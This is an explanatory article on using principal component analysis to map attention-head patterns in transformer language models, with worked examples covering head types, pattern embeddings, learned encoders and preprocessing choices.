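# Principal component analysis of attention-head patterns: what the leading components show about head function

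## What are attention-head patterns, and what does PCA do with them?

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at each position. Most of its parts work on one position at a time. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, and a model may have hundreds or thousands of them. A head's attention pattern for a given text is a table of weights showing how much each token draws on itself and on each token before it.

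Principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method from the early twentieth century, takes measurements of many objects and finds the few directions along which the objects differ most. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, apply it to attention patterns to get an overview of a model's heads. One direction might separate heads that attend mainly to the first token of a text from heads that attend to nearby tokens. Much of the difficulty in interpreting the results arises because such a direction describes where heads attend but not what they do with the information there.

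### How a head computes its pattern

The network keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, at every position, and each layer adds its results to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. A head reads from the stream at some positions and writes to it at another.

From the vector x(t) at position t, a head computes three shorter vectors, each by multiplying x(t) with a matrix of learned weights. They are the query q(t) = W_Q x(t), the key k(t) = W_K x(t) and the value v(t) = W_V x(t). The dot product of one token's query with another token's key (multiply matching entries, then add up) gives a raw score z(t, j), which says how well position j matches what the head's weights select for position t. Practical models also divide this score by a constant. The softmax function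 then turns the raw scores into positive weights that sum to one. As *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) writes the rule, the weight that token t places on token j is

A(t, j) = exp z(t, j) / (exp z(t, 0) + exp z(t, 1) + … + exp z(t, t)).

The sum in the denominator stops at position t because of the causal mask. A token can attend to itself and to earlier tokens but not to later ones, since the model has to predict those.

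Take the text "The cat sat down" as four tokens, and an invented head whose tokens attend mostly one step back. Suppose the raw scores for "sat" are 0 on "The", 1.95 on "cat" and 0.69 on itself. Their exponentials are about 1, 7 and 2, which add up to 10, so the weights are 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20. The same arithmetic for every token might give this pattern:

| Reading token | The | cat | sat | down |
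|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| sat | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |
| down | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

Each row corresponds to the token that is attending, and each column to a token it can attend to. Every row sums to one, and the causal mask sets the entries above the diagonal to zero. "The" is the first token and can attend only to itself, so its weight would be 1.00 for any head in any model with a causal mask.

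The head then weights the value vectors by the pattern, so position t receives the sum of A(t, j) v(j) over all j. For "sat", this is 0.1 times the value vector of "The", plus 0.7 times that of "cat", plus 0.2 times its own. The head multiplies this sum by an output matrix W_O and adds the result to the residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues split a head's computation into two parts that one can study separately. The query and key weights affect the output only through the attention pattern, and only as the product of W_Q (transposed) and W_K. This product is the QK circuit, which determines where a head attends. The value and output weights enter only as the product W_O W_V, the OV circuit, which determines what effect a token has when another token attends to it. In the paper's thought experiment, a model runs twice, and the second run uses the attention patterns recorded during the first.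 If the model has only attention layers, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens. A PCA of attention patterns describes only what the QK circuit does, so two heads that PCA cannot distinguish may still move different information.

### Four behaviours and their direct scores

Some patterns recur so often that researchers have named the heads that show them. They can score a head for each named type without PCA, by averaging chosen cells of its pattern.

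| Behaviour | Where token t attends | Direct score | Score for "The cat sat down" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-token | itself | mean of A(t, t) | 0.38 |
| Previous-token | position t − 1 | mean of A(t, t − 1) | 0.75 |
| First-token | position 0 | mean of A(t, 0) | 0.50 |
| Induction | the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token | mean weight on that token | none, as no token repeats |

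The three numbers in the last column add up to well over one, although the attention in each row of the pattern sums to one. The excess comes from double counting at the start of the text. For "The", the current token is also the first token, and for "cat", the previous token is also the first token. Without those two rows, the scores fall to 0.15, 0.73 and 0.10, and the head is recognizable as a previous-token head. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) sorts heads by whether the current token, the first token or some other token most often contributes most. It avoids part of the double-counting problem by excluding position 0, where two of its labels coincide. The overlap hardly matters in texts of hundreds of tokens.

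Small differences in how a score is defined also change its value. The documentation for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.head_detector module*, part of a widely used interpretability library, defines a score computed by multiplying the pattern cell by cell with a template of ones and zeros, summing the results, and dividing by the total attention in the pattern. For the head above, a previous-token template gives 2.25 / 4, or 0.56, compared with 0.75 for the mean along the diagonal. The first token has no previous token, so its row counts only in the denominator. Options to leave out attention to the first token or to the current one shift the score again.

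Current-token heads attend mainly to the token at their own position, so they move little information between positions, but they can still change the information at that position. Elhage and colleagues noticed some heads of this kind whose OV circuits have large negative eigenvalues, which means roughly that each head writes back the reverse of what it reads. They suggest that these heads may delete information that earlier layers left in the residual stream.

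Previous-token heads are the least controversial of the named types. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe it as widely accepted that these heads form in many language models. They define a head's previous-token score as the mean attention weight from each token to the one before it, over ten samples of ordinary training text. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, computed previous-token, induction and first-token scores, along with the share of attention within a window of five tokens, for all 192 heads of a model with 114 million parameters. Their strongest previous-token head scored 0.971 on short children's stories, close to the maximum of 1.

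Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether the label "previous-token head" fairly describes such a head or only its most visible behaviour. The test used small two-layer models and was part of a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. Scherlis replaced a head's real attention with exact attention to the previous token and measured the model's loss, its average prediction error. This idealised pattern recovered 99% of the difference in loss between the intact model and the model with the head removed, so the small departures from the ideal hardly mattered for those heads.

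The most common behaviour is attention to the first token. This token attracts weight regardless of its content, and researchers often call it an attention sink. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) scores a head by the average weight that the first token receives from all tokens. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the most attention of any token in 98% of heads.

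The usual explanation is that softmax weights must sum to one, so a head has to place its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token is always available. Elhage and colleagues saw this in induction heads, which attend to the first token and do nothing when there is no match. Attending to the first token has little effect if its value vector is close to zero, an approximation that *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* adopts from earlier work. The head's output then comes almost entirely from the remaining share of attention, 1 − A(t, 0), so first-token attention controls the size of the output. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work that treats the sink as an implicit "no-op" (an instruction to do nothing), but also a recent analysis that disputes this and finds that the sink carries global information which shapes the model's output.

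*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports an attempt to move spare attention off the first token. The developers gave each head an extra learnable score that competes with the real tokens in the softmax and absorbs weight without belonging to any of them. If heads attend to the first token only because spare attention has to go somewhere, this score should replace it. The score took most of the sink attention in some heads, but the first token stayed dominant in others, and the developers left the score out of their final design.

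Induction heads depend on content as well as position. If "Marie Curie" appears early in a text and "Marie" appears again, an induction head at the second "Marie" attends to "Curie" and raises the probability that "Curie" comes next. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by both prefix matching, which is attending to the token that came next last time, and copying, which is raising that token's probability. Only prefix matching is visible in the attention pattern. To measure it, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) feeds the model a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again, and averages the weight that each token in the second copy places on the token after its counterpart in the first. Because the tokens are random, the head can't rely on ordinary word statistics. If the sequence has length L, the score is the mean of A(t, t − L + 1)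 over the second copy, so the test can't distinguish an induction head from a head that always attends L − 1 tokens back unless L is varied.

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that only about 3% of the heads in Meta's Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more on repeated random sequences, though some reach 0.98. In the small model of S and colleagues, the best induction head scored only 0.250. Scores from different papers are not directly comparable. Here the models differ, and the second score was measured on stories, where exact repeats are less regular than in a sequence built to repeat.

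In the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues worked out, induction heads also depend on previous-token heads. A previous-token head in an earlier layer first writes information about the preceding token into each position, so the position of "Curie" records that "Marie" came before it. The induction head computes its keys from this information, so the query at the second "Marie" matches the key at "Curie". The layers in S and colleagues' model partly fit this order. All five induction heads they detected are in layer 12, and the previous-token heads are mostly in layers 1 to 5, though one of the three strongest is in layer 10.

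### Why map every head

A direct score detects only behaviour that someone thought to define. To find anything else, a researcher has to look at patterns by eye, and there are too many. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32) and InternLM2-20B has 2,304 (48 layers of 48), according to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, and each head produces a new pattern on every text. A head is also harder to picture than a single neuron because it combines two circuits and acts across a whole text, according to *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool from the AI company Anthropic for inspecting heads. The tool opens with a scatter plot of all heads on metrics the user picks, since heads at the extremes of a metric often do something interpretable.

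Van Deursen, Izadi and colleagues (2026) argue that detailed explanations of single behaviours often fail to carry over to other settings or require too many resources for larger studies, so they collect attention patterns from many code-completion tasks instead. *Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models* starts from a similar complaint, that in many papers researchers inspect patterns by hand, and only after picking out heads of interest. The project embeds the heads of several models in a common space, and PCA is one step in its pipeline. PCA is useful here because it derives directions from the data, so nobody has to name the behaviours in advance.

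### PCA step by step

PCA needs each head as a row of numbers, with the same features in the same order for every head. There are several ways to turn patterns into rows, but the mathematics is the same for all of them. With n heads and p features, the table has n rows and p columns. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) explains the mathematics as follows.

The first step is to centre the data by subtracting each column's mean from its entries. A row of zeros then represents the average head, and a positive entry means that a head has more of a feature than average. Centring also removes whatever all the heads have in common, so PCA describes only how they differ. For example, if every head placed exactly half its attention on the first token, that column would become all zeros and first-token attention would drop out of the analysis.

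The next step is to form the covariance matrix S, a square table with one row and one column per feature. The entry for features i and j is the product of the two centred features, summed over all heads and divided by n − 1. The diagonal entries are the variances of the individual features. An off-diagonal entry is positive if its two features tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.

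Now look for the direction along which the heads spread out most. A direction is a list a of p numbers whose squares sum to one. Multiplying each centred feature by its number in a and adding up gives every head one position along the direction, and the variance of these positions is aᵀSa. The task is to make this as large as possible while keeping the length of a fixed, so that nobody can inflate the variance merely by scaling a up. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint, one maximises

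aᵀSa − λ(aᵀa − 1),

and setting the derivative to zero gives

Sa = λa.

A vector that a matrix stretches without turning is an eigenvector of the matrix, and the stretch factor λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides of Sa = λa by aᵀ shows that aᵀSa = λ, so the eigenvalue is the variance along that direction. The first principal component is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The second has the next largest, lies at right angles to the first, and gives positions that are uncorrelated with those along the first. The process continues until there are p components. Software often gets the same result from a singular value decomposition of the centred table, without forming S.

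The numbers in a are the loadings, one per feature, and they show which features the component contrasts. Each head's position along the component is its score. These scores differ from the direct scores above, which do not come from PCA. A component's explained variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. That sum equals the sum of the variances of the original features. Many analysts keep enough components to reach about 70% of the variance, a cut-off that Jolliffe and Cadima call common but subjective.

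The sign of a component is arbitrary. If the vector a solves the eigenvalue equation, so does −a, with the same eigenvalue. Replacing a with −a flips the sign of every loading and score on that component, so different software may return mirror images of the same plot. Readers therefore need to see the loadings to interpret a phrase like "heads with high scores on the first component".

Jolliffe and Cadima illustrate how people interpret loadings using nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component accounts for 78.8% of the variance, and all nine loadings have the same sign, so it amounts to overall size. The second accounts for 16.7% and contrasts the three length measurements with the six for height and width, which is an aspect of shape. On the plot of these two components, the teeth form a compact group, which probably belongs to one species, and a looser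 group from some related animal. People who knew about teeth interpreted the components as size and shape and made the claim about species, based on the axes and positions that PCA supplied.

### Eight heads worked in full

Suppose a tiny model has eight heads, each described by three features: the shares of its attention that go to the current token, the previous token and the first token. Two are current-token heads with shares (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), two are previous-token heads with shares (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and four attend mainly to the first token, with shares (0.1, 0.1, 0.8).

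The column means are 0.275, 0.275 and 0.450. Subtracting them gives the centred data:

| Heads | Current | Previous | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two current-token heads | 0.525 | −0.175 | −0.350 |
| Two previous-token heads | −0.175 | 0.525 | −0.350 |
| Four first-token heads | −0.175 | −0.175 | 0.350 |

The variance of the current-token share is (2 × 0.525² + 6 × 0.175²) / 7 = 0.105. The other entries of the covariance matrix follow in the same way:

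| | Current | Previous | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.105 | −0.035 | −0.070 |
| Previous | −0.035 | 0.105 | −0.070 |
| First | −0.070 | −0.070 | 0.140 |

Multiplying the matrix by the direction (1, 1, −2) gives 0.105 − 0.035 + 0.140 = 0.21 in the first row, the same in the second, and −0.070 − 0.070 − 0.280 = −0.42 in the third. The result is 0.21 times the original direction, so (1, 1, −2) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.21. Multiplying by (1, −1, 0) gives (0.14, −0.14, 0), so that direction is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.14. Each row of the matrix sums to zero, so (1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.

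The eigenvalues sum to 0.35, so the first component explains 0.21 / 0.35 = 60% of the variance and the second explains 0.14 / 0.35 = 40%. The third explains none, because each head's three shares sum to one and the heads therefore don't vary in the direction (1, 1, 1). A head's scores on the first two components are enough to place it exactly.

To get loadings of the standard length, divide (1, 1, −2) by √6 and (1, −1, 0) by √2. That gives (0.41, 0.41, −0.82) and (0.71, −0.71, 0), and the heads then have these scores:

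| Heads | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Two current-token heads | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Two previous-token heads | 0.43 | −0.49 |
| Four first-token heads | −0.43 | 0 |

The first component contrasts attention to the first token with all other attention. Current-token and previous-token heads get the same score on it, although their patterns have little in common, and the second component separates them. A zero on the second component means only that a head gives the current and previous tokens equal attention, so first-token heads score zero, and so would a head that split its attention evenly between those two tokens. Flipping the sign of the first component would put the first-token heads at the positive end and change nothing else.

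The order of the components depends on how many heads of each kind are in the collection. First-token attention dominates the first component here because four of the eight heads show it. With four current-token heads and two of each other kind, the first component would be proportional to (2, −1, −1), which contrasts current-token attention with the rest, and it would again explain 60% of the variance. With equal numbers of each kind, the two eigenvalues would tie at 50% of the variance each, and any two perpendicular directions within the plane of the data would serve equally well as the components.

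## How is a head's attention turned into a vector?

PCA needs a table with the same columns for every head, and raw attention patterns don't fit into one. A pattern grows with the length of the text, and the cell in row 9, column 4 refers to different words in different texts. Researchers therefore convert each pattern into a pattern embedding, a vector of fixed length. PCA can only find directions among the features in that vector, so the choice of embedding largely determines which differences between heads it can detect.

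The lengths in this table are for a text of 256 tokens.

| Embedding | Length | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Flattened pattern | 32,896 | Nothing, but all heads must read the same text |
| Distance profile | 256 | Which tokens a head attends to |
| Average over reading positions | 256 | Which tokens do the attending |
| Handcrafted features | often 4 to 21 | Anything that no feature measures |
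| Learned encoder | a few hundred | Hard to know in advance |

### Flattened patterns and distance profiles

The simplest embedding lists the cells on and below the diagonal in one row, which has n(n + 1)/2 entries for a text of n tokens. This keeps the whole pattern, including behaviour that depends on content, such as induction. But each column must represent the same pair of tokens for every head, so all the heads must be run on the same text, split into the same tokens. Models with different vocabularies usually split a text differently, so their heads usually can't be put in the same table.

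PCA also treats neighbouring cells as unrelated features. For example, one head might put all its attention on the previous token, another on the token two back, and a third on the first token of the text. In any row where these are three different tokens, each pair of heads differs by 1 in exactly two cells, so their squared distance is 2. The previous-token head is therefore as far from the two-back head as it is from the first-token head, although looking one token back seems closely related to looking two back.

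A distance profile averages the pattern along its diagonals. Its entry for distance k is the mean of A(t, t − k) over all positions t that have a token k places before them. The entries no longer refer to particular words, so many texts can contribute to one profile.

For some heads, a distance profile loses little information. The post *contextual attention heads in the first layer of gpt 2* splits the attention of heads in GPT-2 small into a part that depends on position and a part that depends on content. Six heads in the first layer have the same positional part, which decays exponentially over about 50 tokens. They are similar enough in other respects that the author merges them into one circuit, which roughly records which tokens occurred among the last 50. A PCA of distance profiles would correctly place these heads together. A distance profile loses more for induction heads, because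 the distance to the earlier occurrence of the current token changes from one repeat to the next. On ordinary text, their weight therefore spreads over many distances and can look like vague long-range attention.

First-token attention disappears from a distance profile in a similar way. The first token is t places back from position t, so a head that gives it all its attention puts its weight at a different distance in every row. If the profile is the sum of the weights at each distance divided by the text length n, such a head has a flat profile, with the value 1/n at every distance.

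An early solution, from 2020, gave such tokens their own features. *How Far Does BERT Look At*, by Guan, Leng and colleagues, describes each of the 384 heads in BERT-large with 21 numbers. BERT-large is an older language model whose tokens can attend to both earlier and later tokens. One number measures the attention a token gives itself, and four measure the attention given to tokens that tend to attract it everywhere: BERT's start marker, its separator, the comma and the full stop. The other 16 cover windows of increasing distance, each one sixteenth of the text long. Each bit of attention counts toward exactly one number, so the 21 numbers add up to one.

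Guan and colleagues averaged these numbers over 1,000 samples from a question-answering dataset and sorted the heads into four clusters. "Diagonal" heads attend to nearby tokens, "vertical" heads attend to the special tokens, and "dense" heads spread their attention widely. The largest cluster, with 34% of the heads, mixes dense and vertical attention. When the researchers refitted the clusters on random halves of the data, 94% to 96% of the assignments stayed the same. The grouping is therefore reproducible, but three or five clusters were also stable, and the researchers preferred four partly because people could interpret them.

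Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, combine position and distance in a more exact form. They approximate a head's average pattern by

P(t, j) = exp(α(j) + ρ(t − j)) / Z(t),

where α(j) is a preference for position j, ρ(t − j) is a preference for a distance, and Z(t) makes each row sum to one. The vector α can capture an attention sink and ρ can capture locality. For a text of 4,096 tokens this takes 8,192 numbers, against about 8.4 million cells on and below the diagonal. Fitting α and ρ requires only the column sums and diagonal sums of the pattern.

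To save computation, Li and colleagues replaced some heads' attention with such a fixed pattern halfway through training, so the model no longer had to compute it for every text. In a model with 124 million parameters, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.77%. A description that ignores the text's content was evidently good enough for those heads. But the researchers had picked heads whose patterns varied little between texts, and the rest of the model had half its training left to adapt. Replacing randomly chosen heads, with the same number in each layer, nearly doubled the increase in perplexity.

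### Averaging over reading positions

Averaging each column of a pattern gives the average attention that each token receives. This vector clearly shows sinks and any words that attract attention from everywhere, but it loses the relation between a token and the token it attends to. In a text of n tokens, an ideal current-token head gives every column an average of 1/n. An ideal previous-token head gives the first column 2/n, the last column 0 and every other column 1/n. With 256 tokens, the two vectors differ in only two entries, by about 0.004 each, so PCA on these averages can hardly separate two of the most familiar behaviours.

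Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, use a weighted version, which they call marginal attention. For head h, the marginal attention of token j is

m(h, j) = ‖W_O v(j)‖ × (1/n) × Σ A(t, j),

where the sum runs over all reading positions t. The factor ‖W_O v(j)‖ is the length of the vector that the head would write if it put all its attention on token j. A first token with a near-zero value vector therefore counts for little, however much attention it attracts.

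On one text, this gives a table with a row for each head and a column for each token. Adding up the rows gives a profile of how much attention each token gets from the whole model. Maiorca and colleagues computed this profile for 67 open models, with between 0.27 and 117 billion parameters, on 850 documents. To compare models that split text differently, they spread each token's value over its characters. They then measured the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, between each model's profile and the consensus of the others. The correlation averaged 0.87 for the same document and 0.02 for different documents, so which words receive the most attention overall depends much more on the text than on the model.

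Adding up the columns instead gives one number per head, its share of the model's total marginal attention. These shares hardly depend on the text. When the researchers computed a model's profile of shares on each half of the documents, the two profiles agreed at 0.99, compared with 0.37 between models of different architectures. Both comparisons use profiles averaged into ten bins by network depth, because heads in different models have no one-to-one correspondence. With heads kept separate, a single document's profile still agreed at 0.95 with the model's average over the other documents.

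The 0.99 shows that a head's typical output size is a stable property of a model. It isn't evidence that heads keep the same attention pattern on every text. Every row of a pattern sums to one, so without the factor ‖W_O v(j)‖ each head's total would be exactly 1, whether it attends to the previous token or to the first. All the variation between heads comes from how much they write, given where they attend. A single number per head is no use by itself for a PCA of heads, although one could add it to other features to separate active heads from idle ones.

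### The Attention Motifs pipeline

Most of the methods so far compress a pattern in one chosen way. *Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models* instead starts from a set of handcrafted features, each a formula that turns a pattern into one number. Its pipeline runs in this order:

1. Run several language models on varied prompts and record the attention patterns.
2. Compute the handcrafted features of every pattern.
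3. Normalise the table of features and apply PCA.
4. Treat each head as a cloud of points in the PCA space, and measure the distance between every two clouds.
5. Use the distances to place the heads on a common map.

The project's overview doesn't specify the features or the distance measure, but another study gives an example of such features. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) examines whether heads change roles in models that run the same block of layers several times per token. It describes a head with eight numbers. Three are the shares of attention on the current, previous and first tokens. The others are the average distance back, the entropy (how evenly the attention spreads), the concentration on the last five tokens compared with uniform attention, the smallest number of tokens that together hold 90% of the attention,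 and the share on the more recent half of the text.

None of these features refers to a particular word or vocabulary, so heads from different models can go in the same table. The loadings are also easy to interpret. A component that contrasts entropy with previous-token attention, for example, needs little further explanation. However, two heads with the same eight numbers get the same position even if one attends to verbs and the other to brackets. The set has no feature specifically for induction heads, and adding one would require texts with repeated tokens.

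In the Motifs pipeline, PCA has a row for every pattern, so a head that reads 100 prompts becomes a cloud of 100 points. There are many ways to measure the distance between two clouds, and they can rank pairs of heads differently. The simplest is the distance between the centres, which ignores how far each cloud spreads. Another is the average squared distance between a point in one cloud and a point in the other. If the centres are μ₁ and μ₂ and the clouds have total variances V₁ and V₂, this equals

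‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + V₁ + V₂.

Under this measure, a head with a widely spread cloud is far from every other head, even one with an identical cloud, which is at a distance of 2V. The energy distance corrects for this by taking twice the average distance (not squared) between points in different clouds, then subtracting the average distance between points within each cloud. The result is zero only if the two clouds have the same distribution, so it responds to differences in spread and shape as well as in centre.

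One standard method for the last step is classical multidimensional scaling, which finds coordinates that reproduce a table of distances as closely as possible. If the table contains the distances between the centres, the method gives the same map as a PCA of the centres. With most other distances, the map's axes have no loadings on the original features. One can then interpret a head's position on the map only through its neighbours, but the loadings from the third step still describe the patterns. The project offers interactive tools for both kinds of inspection, including one that finds heads with similar patterns and one for known classes of heads.

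### Learned encoders

*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to learn features instead of defining them by hand. The model, AP-MAE, treats an attention pattern as a greyscale image. It cuts a pattern of 256 by 256 cells into squares of 32 by 32, drops the squares above the diagonal, hides half of the rest and learns to fill in the hidden ones. To do this well, it has to pick up regularities such as stripes that continue from one square into the next.

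The patterns come from StarCoder2, a family of code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters and 720, 1,152 and 1,920 heads, respectively. The researchers trained a separate AP-MAE for each model, on 72 million patterns. They used only patterns from correct completions, as a precaution against outliers that might disrupt training. After training, the encoder turns each pattern into a vector of 512 numbers.

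AP-MAE trained successfully only after Katzy and colleagues replaced the attention weights with their logarithms. In a typical pattern, a few tokens receive most of the attention, and on the raw scale they also account for most of the error. If the model reconstructs a weight of 0.9 as 0.8 and a weight of 0.01 as 0.001, the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.00008, so improving the large weight reduces the loss far more. On a logarithmic scale, the squared errors are about 0.014 and 5.3, so the small weight matters most. An otherwise identical AP-MAE without the logarithm filled the hidden squares with corrupted patterns, while the version with it recovered the main structures. The researchers compared the two versions by eye because losses on the two scales are not comparable.

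They also tested each encoder with its decoder on patterns from the other two StarCoder2 models. The table gives the reconstruction losses in thousandths.

| AP-MAE trained on | Tested on 3B | Tested on 7B | Tested on 15B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 3B | 7.07 | 7.78 | 9.53 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 7.55 | 7.17 | 9.29 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 9.57 | 10.05 | 7.59 |

An AP-MAE trained on the 3B model works well on the 7B model, and vice versa. Transfer between the 15B model and the smaller ones gives a loss 22% to 40% higher than that of an AP-MAE trained on the target model. Katzy and colleagues say the differences are often within one standard deviation, but that deviation measures how much individual patterns vary, so a consistent rise in the average can still be real. All three models belong to one family and were given only Java code, so it is unclear whether an encoder trained on their patterns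 would suit a general chat model given English text.

A low reconstruction loss also doesn't guarantee that distances between embeddings match human judgements of similarity. AP-MAE does group patterns with similar diagonal stripes, as a person would, even when the stripes are in different places, which isn't possible with flattened patterns. But it puts similar square structures of different sizes into different groups. The researchers attribute this to the training method, which treats the image as a whole rather than as a combination of smaller shapes.

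To find recurring patterns, the researchers collected about 110,000 patterns from every head, across ten code tasks and one with random input. They reduced each pattern's 512 numbers to eight with UMAP, a nonlinear alternative to PCA, and then used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points. They did this separately for each head because the standard procedure required too much computation for a combined set of 79 to 211 million patterns. The clusters form an inventory of what each head does, which the researchers later used to predict whether a completion is correct. Clusters from different heads have no set correspondence, so the inventory isn't a map of heads like the one in the Motifs project.

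A researcher can also embed heads by their weights instead of their attention patterns. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) represents each of the 512 heads in Llama 3.2-1B by leading singular vectors for its queries and keys, which mark the directions that most affect its attention. Heads with closer embeddings tended to produce more similar attention. This approach requires no prompts, but it describes what a head could respond to, which may differ from what it encounters in ordinary text.

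### How preprocessing changes the components

Researchers make several choices before PCA that can change the leading components as much as switching models would. The most familiar is how to scale the features. In the fingerprint used by Olszowiec and colleagues, shares of attention lie between 0 and 1, but the concentration on the last five tokens exceeds 10 for some heads. If the concentration has a standard deviation of 4 and a share has one of 0.2, their variances are 16 and 0.04, and the first component will reflect almost nothing but the concentration. Olszowiec and colleagues therefore standardise every feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

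Standardising gives each feature the same variance, so a behaviour measured by several features has more influence on the leading components. For example, a head that attends mostly to the first token has a high first-token share, a high average distance and little attention on the recent half of the text. If three of eight standardised features were perfectly correlated and the other five were independent, the three would form a component with an eigenvalue of 3 out of a total of 8. It would explain 37.5% of the variance, against 12.5% for each of the others. Adding a fourth perfectly correlated feature would raise that share to 4/9, or 44%, without adding information about the heads. Olszowiec and colleagues found that their eight features amount to only about two independent directions, with an effective rank between 1.7 and 2.4.

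Taking logarithms of the attention weights, as AP-MAE does, makes the difference between 0.0001 and 0.001 as large as the difference between 0.1 and 1. This may help an encoder recover faint stripes, but in a PCA of flattened patterns it can make negligible weights dominate the components.

Researchers also have to decide how to handle attention that is large enough to dominate the vector. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) leaves distance zero out of its distance histograms because attention peaks at the current token and would dominate them. In most language models, the problem is attention to the first token. Researchers can keep it as a feature, or remove it and rescale the remaining weights so that each row sums to one again.

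In the eight-head example from the previous section, the first component contrasted first-token attention with everything else and explained 60% of the variance. If we remove the first-token share and rescale the rest, the current-token heads give 0.89 to the current token and 0.11 to the previous one, and the previous-token heads do the reverse. The four first-token heads give 0.5 to each, so they look the same as heads that divide all their attention evenly between those two tokens. The contrast between current and previous tokens now explains all the variance. Rescaling also magnifies very small weights. One head in Ouro-1.4B, a looped model that Olszowiec and colleagues examined, gives 94% of its attention to the first token, so rescaling would multiply its other weights by about 17.

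Text length affects even features that seem unrelated to it. S and colleagues measured attention within a window of five tokens on passages of 64 tokens. A head with uniform attention has 5/64, or 7.8%, of its attention in that window at the end of such a passage, but would have only 0.12% at the end of a text of 4,096 tokens. The windows of Guan and colleagues grow with the text, so attention to a token 12 positions back falls into the second window in a text of 160 tokens and into the first in a text of 320. If a collection mixes lengths, PCA may return a component that mainly reflects text length.

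Olszowiec and colleagues try to prevent this by comparing distance, entropy and concentration with the number of tokens a head could attend to. This works for heads that spread their attention evenly, but less well for heads with a fixed reach. A head that always gives half its attention to the last five tokens has a concentration of 2 when 20 tokens are visible and 20 when 200 are visible, although its behaviour is the same. Cutting all texts to one length, as Katzy and colleagues do, is safer, but the results then apply only to that length.

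The prompts determine which behaviours can appear. On text without repeats, an induction head may look the same as an idle head that attends to the first token. Katzy and colleagues fed the StarCoder2 models random tokens and found few recognisable structures in the attention patterns. Some diagonal stripes remained, but the square structures common on real code did not appear. A PCA on random tokens could therefore rank the same heads quite differently from one on Java files. When comparing models, it helps to give them the same texts, since the marginal-attention results show how strongly the text determines which words attract attention.

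### What averaging each head hides

Many studies average a head's embedding over all texts before comparing heads. This removes the quirks of individual texts, but it also removes any systematic change in what the head does from text to text. The covariance matrix splits exactly into a part that averaging preserves and a part that it removes.

Let x(h, m) be the embedding of head h on text m, x̄(h) the average for that head over all texts, and x̄ the average over all heads and texts. Then

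x(h, m) − x̄ = [x̄(h) − x̄] + [x(h, m) − x̄(h)].

The first bracket is the difference between this head and the average head. The second is the difference between this text and the head's usual behaviour. To get covariances, multiply each side by its own transpose and average over all heads and texts. The mixed terms cancel, because a head's deviations from its own average sum to zero. What remains is

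S_total = S_between + S_within.

The sum is exact if every head has patterns from the same number of texts and every covariance is normalized by the number of terms rather than by one less. A PCA of averaged heads uses only S_between, while a PCA with one row per pattern uses S_total.

Suppose four invented heads read two texts, and the only feature is the share of attention on the previous token:

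| Head | Text 1 | Text 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The total variance is 0.12, of which 0.08 lies between heads and 0.04 within them. All of the within-head variance comes from head C, which is a previous-token head on one text and something else on the other. Averaging over the two texts gives head C the same vector as head B, which behaves the same way on both.

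Leaving the patterns unaveraged can also cause a problem, because differences between texts can outweigh differences between heads. For example, two of another four heads might always give 0.1 of their attention to the previous token and the other two 0.4, while all four give 0.1 to the first token on one text and 0.5 on another. After averaging, first-token attention is the same for every head, so the only component is previous-token attention. Without averaging, first-token attention has a variance of 0.04 and previous-token attention has 0.0225. The first component is then first-token attention, with 64% of the variance, and it separates the two texts but not the heads. If all the heads were run on the same texts, subtracting each text's average over the heads removes this shared effect and keeps the changes specific to a head.

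Olszowiec and colleagues found such a shared effect in real models, though they compared passes through the looped layers rather than different texts. They divided how far a head's fingerprint moves between passes by how far apart different heads are. This ratio ranged from 0.02 to 0.44 across their eight models, so heads mostly kept their identity. Ouro-1.4B had the highest ratio. After its first pass, nearly all the heads they examined began attending to the first token. Subtracting the average movement of all heads lowered the model's ratio from 0.44 to 0.24.

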